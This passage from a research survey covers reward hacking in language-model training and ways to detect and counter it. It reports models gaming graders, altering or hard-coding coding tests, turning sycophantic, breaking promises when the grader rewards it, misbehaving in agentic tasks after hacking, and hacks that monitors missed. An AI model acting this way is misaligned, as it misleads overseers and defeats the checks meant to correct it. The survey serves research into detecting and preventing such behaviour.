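In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward was a fixed formula, with no judge or written principles. It gave points for case citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The trained model largely stopped answering the questions.

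On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the policy seldom gave a verdict. The prompt required each response to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share that did so fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. In one case, the original model correctly answered a question about a contract clause in two words. The trained policy wrote 203 words about the clause and never said yes or no.

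Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and argue that it is the best response to such a reward. Without a penalty for a missing verdict, leaving it out doesn't lower the score, but giving a short, direct answer does. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their formula, compared with an average of about 1.0 in the second half of training.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge a simpler explanation, that many responses may have reached the 256-token limit before getting to the verdict, which had to come last. The formula kept rewarding extra length beyond what could fit, and the average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Testing the policy with a higher limit would show how much of the effect was a learned habit of not answering. Sahoo and Shenk haven't done this, so the experiment doesn't yet support calling the behavior "strategic".

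It is also unclear whether the policy became worse at law. When it gave a verdict, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before training, but this rests on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it gave five verdicts and got one right. The study used a single training run, but it still shows that a reward for appearing expert can rise steadily while the answers become nearly useless, whether because of a learned habit or because the policy ran out of space.

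### From answer quality to rules of behaviour

Of these cases, only the reassurance in Constitutional AI comes from training on principles about how an assistant should behave, and Bai and colleagues didn't measure how common it was. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the quality of medical and science answers, He and colleagues studied instruction following, and Sahoo and Shenk used a formula.

The judges' errors on medical criteria probably carry over to principles of behaviour, because they concern how a judge matches text to a criterion. Many principles have more than one part. For example, a principle may require a refusal to include a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A judge that often accepts half of a two-part medical criterion could accept the apology alone. A judge might also accept a vague expression of concern when a principle requires an explanation of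 harm. How often this would happen is much less certain, since a short refusal gives a judge less to misread than a long medical answer.

Some criteria in the medical rubrics resemble principles of behaviour. During training, the share of safety disclaimers that the policy supplied, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, the largest increase of any type of criterion. Compliance with prohibitions, such as not inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59.4 to 53.0 per cent. A constitution that rewards caveats, empathy or explanations of harm could produce similar padding, and "you are valued" may be an early example.

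Many safety rules are prohibitions, though, and a response that says almost nothing breaks none of them. Such rules make evasion and over-refusal more likely than padding. Rule Based Rewards included both requirements and prohibitions, so a model could not easily raise its reward by lengthening a refusal or giving an empty reply.

An exploitation rate would be harder to calculate for a constitution than for a medical rubric. On medical and science criteria, each panel model agreed with the majority of the other two at least 95 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues compared judges on OpenAI's Model Spec, each pair agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. With so little agreement, requiring unanimous rejection would miss many real violations, and a majority vote would count many differences of interpretation as exploits.

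## How to tell compliance from exploitation of the critic

Learning to comply and learning to exploit the critic both raise the training score, so the score can't show which has happened. If the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the policy may be complying more often, using a feature that the critic overrates, or doing some of each.

Testing the policy on new prompts doesn't distinguish compliance from exploitation if the same critic scores the answers. A second critic can help if it makes different errors. Suppose the training critic gives flattering answers 0.2 extra points and the second critic doesn't. As more of the policy's answers become flattering, the gap between the critics' average scores grows towards 0.2. If both critics overrate flattery equally, the gap doesn't grow, and comparing their scores won't reveal the exploit.

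### Evaluating with the training judge

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2024. Its main automatic evaluation of Rule Based Rewards used a judge's verdicts on the same yes-or-no statements as the training reward. Mu and colleagues tested on separate prompts and turned the judge's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts without fitted weights, but they accepted that "correlated errors" might remain. They therefore added other safety classifiers and a blind human evaluation on 353 prompts, 70 of which called for a firm refusal.

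One of their comparisons shows how to look for shared errors. Three graders marked responses to the same 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each grader found no disallowed content.

| Grader | Helpfulness data only | Human safety data added | Rule Based Rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the training statements | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
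| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier | 85.7 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

The Rule Based Rewards policy scored 27 points higher than the helpfulness-only policy when graded by its own judge, but only about 10 points higher when graded by Llama Guard 2. This is more likely because Llama Guard 2 is more lenient towards the helpfulness-only policy's responses than because the Rule Based Rewards policy learned to exploit its judge. The policy trained on human safety data never trained against that judge, yet its improvement shrinks similarly, from 30 points to 13. It also leads the Rule Based Rewards policy by 3 to 4 points under all three graders, and that lead should have been noticeably smaller under the judge if the Rule Based Rewards policy had been exploiting it.

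A policy that never trained against the critic is therefore a useful control. The comparison is limited because the moderation model also selected these prompts and helped filter the training data, and because all three graders could miss the same kind of violation.

The blind human evaluation is less vulnerable than the main automatic evaluation to errors that language models share. It used different prompts from the automatic one, but both ranked the three policies in the same order on the combined measure of safety and over-refusal. The evaluators know the rules well, which makes their labels more consistent, but people outside the research team might read the rules differently.

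### The self-internalisation gap

Repeated human evaluation is slow, and the panel of three stronger models that Mahmoud and colleagues used to check their training judges is expensive. They also propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that needs no outside grader. It compares the probability the policy assigns to a good answer with and without the rubric in its prompt.

1. The policy receives the question with the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers.
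2. A program records the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer in that setting.
3. The program removes the rubric and has the same policy score the same answers again.
4. It subtracts the value with the rubric from the value without it, then averages over all answers and questions.

In symbols,

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\Big]$$

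Here x_i is a question, C_i is its rubric, y_ij is one of the K answers written with the rubric in view, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 questions and ten answers to each. The result is normally negative, because the answers are more likely with the rubric they were written with than without it. Its negation estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

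Suppose an answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. Its contribution is the second value minus the first, or −0.3. If training raises the second value to −1.0 without changing the first, the contribution becomes −0.1. The policy is then closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it. There is no obvious reason why training that only teaches the policy to mislead the judge would produce this change.

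The measure makes sense only if answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with a weak judge. The panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 in the medical run and between 0.65 and 0.69 in the science run, with no decline. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 and 0.65 when it could see the rubric, higher than any trained policy scored without it.

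In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that rise during most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. With a weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened again, while with a strong judge it kept narrowing until the end. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest reward, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or next to the final checkpoint.

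A developer could therefore keep the checkpoint with the smallest gap. The table shows how this would have worked in the medical runs with the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated these runs with larger policies.

| Policy size (billion weights) | Step with the smallest gap | Step with the highest reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 250 | 250 |
| 14 | 200 | 200 |
| 32 | 325 | 400 |

Choosing checkpoints this way would have reduced the reference reward by at most 0.13 per cent, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for trusting the training judge. A developer still has to train past the best checkpoint to recognise it.

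Answers grew 4.1 times longer in the medical run with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing, but only 2.8 times longer with the strong judge, where it kept closing. This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the narrowing, although longer answers could in principle close the gap because they contain many predictable tokens.

The measure assumes the rubric is correct, so it can't detect bad criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing while the panel, judging without the rubric, came to prefer the original model's answers. A small gap is a sign that the policy has absorbed the criteria, which is what a developer checking for compliance wants to know.

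### Searching the training logs

Another approach is to read what the policy wrote during training and look for the point where a suspicious habit began. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent to do this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking appeared. They already knew the bias in each run and its approximate onset.

The agent is a language model with tools for reading samples, counting patterns and running its own analysis programs. It sees the training step, prompt, response, total score and rubric. The researchers withhold the clean reward, the bonus and any description of the bias. The agent typically compares early and late responses, guesses which habit has spread, counts how often it appears at intermediate steps, and narrows down when it began to increase. It may finish without raising an alarm.

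The table compares its estimates with the researchers' dates. The range gives the earliest and latest onset under their 12 combinations of thresholds. The last column is for a simpler monitor, which reads three samples, including the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

| Rewarded feature | Reference onset | Range | Agent | Simple monitor |
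|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing (HealthBench) | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
| "Feel free" closing (HealthBench) | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| Words such as "empower" (VerInstruct) | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part structure (VerInstruct) | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise (HealthBench) | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise (VerInstruct) | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

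The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its errors add up to 120 steps, 82 of them in the run with the three-part structure. If errors are measured from the edge of each range, they add up to only 11 steps. This smaller figure somewhat overstates the agent's accuracy, because the range for the three-part structure is 142 steps wide and almost any reasonable guess would fall within it.

The simple monitor probably failed because it never compared one training step with another. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is harmless, and the phrase becomes suspicious only when it spreads to nearly every answer. Giving the monitor the scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs. A general coding agent with the same underlying language model found hacking in all six runs, but its errors in dating the hacking totalled 198 steps, so the specialised procedure seems to have made the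 dating more accurate.

An agent can date the start of an exploit and still misdescribe the exploit. The agent described the "feel free" habit as inflated length, even though it cited the phrase as evidence, and it described the warm closings as padding with commentary. A developer who trusted those descriptions might fix the wrong thing. In an exploratory trial with another language model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed an onset at step 631 that was actually at step 116.

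Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise false alarms on healthy runs. Each run also had one deliberate bias with a visible pattern, which is easier to spot than the near-misses in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Wang and colleagues say that subtler exploits may need stronger outside evaluation or human help. Still, the agent costs about five US cents per run, which is cheap enough to use it as an early warning.

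### What a model learns from a constitution judge

Even a policy that earns a high score without exploiting the critic may have learned something narrower than the principle. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* using gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The last two are useful because the original model had neither preference, so any change must come from the training.

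The researchers taught the model the constitution in three stages. They first trained it on invented documents describing the rules, then on its own answers to questions where a rule applied, filtered for consistency with the constitution. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model judged the answers against the constitution. They mixed in mathematics, coding and ordinary chat prompts to preserve the model's other skills.

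| Behaviour tested | Result after all three stages |
|---|---|
| Choosing the listed cheeses and American companies | Almost always, compared with rarely before |
| Exploiting a stated flaw in how a short task is graded | Less often than the original model |
| Cheating on coding tasks with contradictory tests | About as often as the original model |
| Lying about facts under pressure | Close to the original rate |
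| Harmful actions in fictional agentic scenarios | About as often, or somewhat more often, depending on the version of the constitution |

The rule against gaming evaluations gives test suites as an example, so it covers the coding tasks. The model followed the rule better in short written tasks, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful", but not when it worked on code over several turns. The judge had rewarded following the rule only in single-turn conversations. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have no reason to expect the difference.

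Lying fell after the first two stages, then returned close to its original rate during reinforcement learning, even though honesty was one of the rules the judge checked. Khursheed and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

### Later training that rewards hacking

Khursheed and colleagues next trained the models in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They used ImpossibleBench to measure the effect. It is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. On one part, Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the original model's hack rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The constitution-trained models also learned to hack.

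The researchers then mixed constitution questions, including some about not gaming a metric, into the same training. These questions made up about a quarter of each training step, and the constitution judge rewarded the answers. The models hacked no less on ImpossibleBench. They could evidently earn one reward for endorsing the rule in conversation and another for breaking it in code. Khursheed and colleagues point out that constitution training in agentic environments, or more of it, might work better.

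They also compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, one told the model to follow them because they were its rules, and one derived them from loyalty to America. The reasons made little difference in most tests. The hacking experiment used only two of the versions, and their results differed no more than those from repeated runs of the same version.

Constitution training may have made the hacks harder to catch. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts to three Claude models acting as monitors, each set to wrongly flag 2 per cent of honest work. On the other part of ImpossibleBench, which uses larger software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The researchers suggest that the constitution-trained models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, which could happen without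 any attempt to hide it.

A separate experiment rewarded breaking the rule against harm. Before breaking their rules, the constitution-trained models usually reasoned that the rules did not apply. Showing them the constitution again did not reverse most of the change. The self-internalisation gap may therefore have a weakness, because it relies on a policy behaving well when it can see the criteria. If training has also worsened that behaviour, the policy's behaviour with and without the criteria could become more alike while compliance falls.

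These results come from one model of one size, with one round of constitution training per version. Every coding environment in the hacking experiment could be exploited, a much harsher test than ordinary training. The experiment shows that a good score from a constitution judge doesn't guarantee resistance to later rewards, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would overcome that resistance.

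### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that already knew about reward hacking and trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

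In that experiment, the hacking came before the safety training, while Khursheed and colleagues taught the constitution first. In both cases, chat-style training improved behaviour in chat-like tests much more reliably than in agentic work. A compliance test therefore needs to include the kinds of task the policy will perform after release, especially those missing from its safety training. Passing is good evidence that the policy complies on those tasks, but it doesn't show why the policy complies.

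### Changing the model's beliefs about the grader

A policy might follow a principle because it has learned the principle or because it expects its grader to reward compliance. Its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards compliance. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two cases by changing what the policy believes about the grader.

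In one experiment, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set claims that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same task, which the model can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

If the model ignores both the leadership and the grader, the two copies should break the promise equally often. If it follows the leadership, the copy that thinks the leadership wants the task finished should break the promise more often. If it follows the grader, that copy should break it less often.

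| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing (%) | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Later in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The later checkpoint clearly followed the grader's preferences. Without a test of the other copy, its 9 per cent rate would look like a strong commitment to honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, the model also followed the grader more often as training went on, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training.

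Training a model to hack had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This supports the test, because a model that has learned to pursue reward by cheating should be more sensitive to that supposed preference.

Højmark and colleagues use fine-tuning because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. In some transcripts, models did this and chose the answer they thought an evaluator would like. Reading a model's reasoning also isn't enough to tell compliance from exploitation. In another set of tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent.

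The documents can have side effects: at the earlier checkpoint, both copies broke the promise less often than the model had before fine-tuning, perhaps because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length. Comparing the copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. A small difference would be harder to interpret, since the model might not have absorbed the documents. The test also can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

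These o3 checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model or a policy trained on a constitution. A developer could adapt the method to a constitution-trained policy by telling one copy that the critic rewards following a given principle and the other that it doesn't. If compliance fell sharply in one copy, the policy would have learned to follow the critic more than the principle.

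### When trained behaviour lasts

Some effects of constitution training survive later training. After the training that rewarded hacking, Khursheed and colleagues' constitution-trained models exploited short written tasks about half as often as the original model given the same training. After the training that rewarded breaking the rule against harm, lying rose in the original model but barely changed in the constitution-trained models. The cheese preference mostly lasted through both kinds of training, while the preference for America often weakened, even when the constitution judge kept rewarding it.

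Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the effects of training can last. Kutasov and colleagues reported that the effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training against covert misbehaviour weakened only slightly during further training for capabilities. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that these effects may have lasted because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

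That explanation fits their own results, but other findings they cite complicate it. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model with the same amount of training. But *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary capabilities training erased some effects of earlier training on alignment documents. Developers can't assume that a model still follows a principle just because no later reward opposed it, so they have to repeat the compliance tests after each new stage of training.

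## Counter-measures and what they have achieved

Developers can counter reward hacking in the training data, the principles, the critic, the rubric, the training run or the finished model. Most published tests cover one counter-measure on one kind of task, which makes the results hard to compare. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several counter-measures on the same models in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their tests included one for sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and one for code gaming, where a model passes visible tests by hard-coding answers or altering the tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

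| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Code gaming (%) | Solutions passing hidden tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| No counter-measure | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on disagreements | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
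| Information bottleneck | 43.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Without a counter-measure, training raised sycophancy by 33.5 points and helpfulness by 34.4. An ideal counter-measure would remove the increase in sycophancy and keep the increase in helpfulness. The auditor, the researchers' own method, came closest. The table has no margins of error, but the auditor also did best on sycophancy and code gaming with the two other models the researchers tested.

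### Fresh violations from the current policy

Better labels, such as the clamped ones in Constitutional AI, can't cover responses that the policy hasn't written yet. The usual remedy is to sample responses from the current policy, label them and retrain the reward model, as Glaese and colleagues did with Sparrow. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its reward model and policy weekly in 2022, and that Meta collected new human preferences weekly over five rounds for LLaMA-2-Chat. Meta's 1,418,091 labels would cost at least $1.4 million at Lambert's 2026 estimate of a dollar or more per label.

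The gains probably shrink with each round. Under Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated rounds, going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d to the final gold score, while going from nine to ten adds only 0.11 · b · d. The gains should also shrink because the policy's responses become harder to rank as it improves, so the new labels contain more errors. Each round also covers only the exploits the policy has produced so far.

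Beigi and colleagues measured the effect of one round of repairing the reward model. They trained a separate model to search for high-scoring exploits, retrained the reward model on what it found, and then trained a policy against the new reward model. This removed 73 per cent of the added sycophancy and 46 per cent of the added code gaming, but also lost 26 per cent of the helpfulness gain. They argue that a policy can eventually get around any one-time repair. More rounds might have closed some of the remaining gap, but the comparison didn't include any.

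Another method in the table finds responses that several reward models score differently, then retrains on them. It preserved more helpfulness but removed only 60 per cent of the added sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues think it missed the rest because reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so they reward many of the same exploits. Averaging several reward models has the same weakness.

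### A new principle for each exploit

When the critic reads the principles, a developer can respond to an exploit by writing a sentence instead of collecting labels. While training with SALMON, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits that seemed to raise the policy's score:

- It gave general advice instead of a concrete solution.
- It praised its own answer, which disrupted the reward model's judgement.
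- It taught more than the user had asked for, for example by adding similar problems after solving a mathematical one.

Sun and colleagues wrote a principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's prompt during reinforcement learning. One was "The AI should avoid commenting its own response". They attribute the reward model's ability to understand prohibitions to the reversed principles in its training data.

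The test of the rule against self-praise used human comparisons of helpfulness, with an added sentence claiming that a response was helpful, accurate and safe. The low scores below imply that the sentence was added to the worse response.

| Principles in the reward model's prompt | Accuracy on ordinary pairs (%) | Accuracy with self-praise added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier version of the model) | 71.8 | 56.3 |
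| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| Safety | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| The added prohibitions | 69.8 | 89.8 |

The helpfulness and safety principles made the reward model much easier to fool, perhaps because the self-praise in the added sentence matched the qualities they called for. The prohibitions fixed this but lowered the score on ordinary pairs by about two points. But the 89.8 per cent partly reflects an easier task, because once the reward model penalises self-praise, it can use the added sentence to identify the worse response.

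Sun and colleagues call the prohibitions "markedly effective", but these figures measure the reward model, not how often the trained policy kept each habit. They also used a separate penalty for long answers to reasoning questions, which may have helped with the third habit. In another experiment, they dropped the safety principles and trained LLaMA-2-Chat for 100 steps to reduce over-refusal. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, which is weak evidence about refusals because MT-Bench measures general conversation.

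This approach only covers exploits that somebody has noticed and described correctly. Sun and colleagues found the exploits in their study by reading responses, and suggest that a language model could do the same. However, Wang and colleagues used an agent to read logs, and it misdescribed some of the habits it found. Writing a principle is even harder when the policy exploits many small grading mistakes, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, because there may be no recognisable habit to forbid.

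### Reward models that flag unusual responses

An information bottleneck limits what a reward model can use. The model compresses each prompt and response into an internal code and calculates the score from that code alone. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the code to predict the preference labels while containing as little other information as possible. In the standard form, the objective is

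$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\lambda\,I(Z;X)$$

Here X is the text, Y is the label and Z is the code. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets how strongly to compress.

Compression should discard details unrelated to the labels, but it can keep a misleading feature that predicts them, such as the apology in compliant refusals.

The codes are also useful for detecting hacking. With four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses had codes far from those of the starting model's responses. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the distance in each direction with the normal spread in that direction:

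$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here z is a response's code, while μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's codes. A program flags a response if the probability of a distance at least that large is below a threshold such as 1 per cent. With a 1 per cent threshold, the program should flag about 1 per cent of the starting model's own responses if their codes are normally distributed. If it flags 10 per cent of the policy's responses, the developer has a reason to investigate or stop the run.

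Miao and colleagues also penalise this distance during training, as an alternative to the KL penalty. The policy can then change its wording freely as long as the codes stay in the usual range. They report that adding the distance penalty improved on the bottleneck alone in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Beigi and colleagues tested the bottleneck reward model from an earlier paper, without the distance penalty. It removed 71 per cent of the added sycophancy but lost 41 per cent of the helpfulness gain, the largest loss in the table.

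An unusual response isn't necessarily bad, since a policy that learns a better kind of refusal may also move away from the starting model's codes. Conversely, the method may miss an exploit that the starting model already uses often, as could have happened with the stock reassurance in Constitutional AI.

### Updating the critic at every step

Retraining a whole reward model after every training step would take too much computation. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, an update that needs less. It uses the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a response. They found that these states were more alike for two responses with the same human preference label than for two with different labels.

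1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a program saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. A small added module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the response to produce a score. The hidden states have little influence at first and more as training continues.
3. After the policy's weights change, the program collects new hidden states for the same responses.
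4. The program treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, then trains the module and the scoring layer on that pair. An extra term in the loss pushes scores apart when they become too similar.

R2M keeps most of the reward model fixed, so the update adds little computation. Huang and colleagues report that it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat test, by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent. Adjusted for length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 per cent, so longer answers may explain some of it. On a summarisation task, the win rate rose by 6.3 per cent.

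R2M needs no new labels, so it adds no new information about the principles. If the highest-scoring response apologises and then gives bomb instructions, the update trains the reward model to prefer it more strongly. R2M may therefore adapt the reward model to the policy's current responses without correcting its mistakes in scoring them.

### A hacker and an auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing trains two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker starts as a copy of the policy and learns to earn high scores while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability, A, that the response is genuinely good.

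The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Beigi and colleagues use preferred responses from the original data as the genuine ones, after checking them against a separate measure of the task. They can't treat everything the Hacker writes as an exploit, because some of it is good, so they calculate

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. C measures how closely the Hacker's response and the preferred one match in the direction they differ from the rejected one, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, G is 1. With that G, a C of 0.2 gives an S of 0.8, which makes the response look suspicious, while a C of 0.9 gives an S of only 0.1.

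Most of the benefit comes from G. With G alone, sycophancy was 38.1 per cent and code gaming was 21.7 per cent, compared with 36.4 and 18.4 per cent for the full method.

Once the Auditor is ready, the researchers train a new policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A^{\gamma}$$

In a test on high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, the reward is multiplied by A squared, so a response with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. This works only if the scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction raises it.

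The reward model gave the two groups almost equal scores, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal representation therefore contains information about exploits that its score doesn't reflect.

In the main comparison, the Auditor removed 93 per cent of the added sycophancy and lost only 2 per cent of the helpfulness gain. It removed 73 per cent of the added code gaming, but the remaining rate was almost five times the starting model's.

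An Auditor is most reliable on the kind of exploit its Hacker found. In a separate test, an Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered the rate of code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, while one trained on code gaming lowered it to 19.6 per cent. An Auditor trained on sycophancy, length and code gaming together lowered it to 21.4 per cent. A developer with many principles may therefore need a Hacker that searches for violations of all of them.

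The method also requires an extra round of reinforcement learning and access to the reward model's internals, which may be unavailable if the judge comes from an outside provider. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data need a different remedy. If the labels favour needless refusals, the Auditor's examples of genuine responses may include such refusals.

### Removing criteria at random

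The most direct remedy for a rubric judge is a stronger judge, but a developer can also change the rubric. A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every step, so a trick that satisfies a common criterion, such as "well-organized", keeps earning points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method requires no extra calls to the judge. It resembles Constitutional AI's random choice of a principle for each label.

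Dropout may help because it gives a steadier reward to a broadly better response than to one that relies on a single trick, though the researchers describe this as an intuition, not an established explanation. Suppose one response leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

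GPT-4o-mini judged the policies' responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored them in evaluation. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for a policy with 8 billion parameters, on HealthBench-Hard after medical training and on ResearchQA after science training.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard: peak | HealthBench-Hard: steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: steps 400–600 |
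|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Compared with training without dropout, dropout raised average scores late in training by at most 7 points on ResearchQA and 3 points on HealthBench-Hard, the latter with a policy of 4 billion weights. Peak scores changed much less. Dropout therefore mainly slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Without dropout, the ResearchQA score fell 21.5 points from its peak, and it still fell 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria.

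Removing 60 per cent of the criteria led to a slightly worse score on HealthBench-Hard late in training than removing none. Repeated criteria are a separate problem, because if two criteria state the same requirement, removing each with a 50 per cent chance eliminates the requirement only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which brought further gains in both subjects at every model size.

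Randomly removing criteria would be risky for absolute prohibitions. If the rule against bomb instructions is missing during a training step, a response that gives them is not penalized and may score higher than a refusal because it is more informative. A developer adapting the method to a constitution should probably keep these prohibitions in place and randomly remove only criteria about style or completeness.

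### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a missing criterion. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a method called RubricArmor to search for missing or vague criteria before training. It repeats the following loop up to seven times for each prompt.

1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and another checks that the fault is real and serious.
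3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The original judge scores the response again. The revision stands only if the response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion about location.

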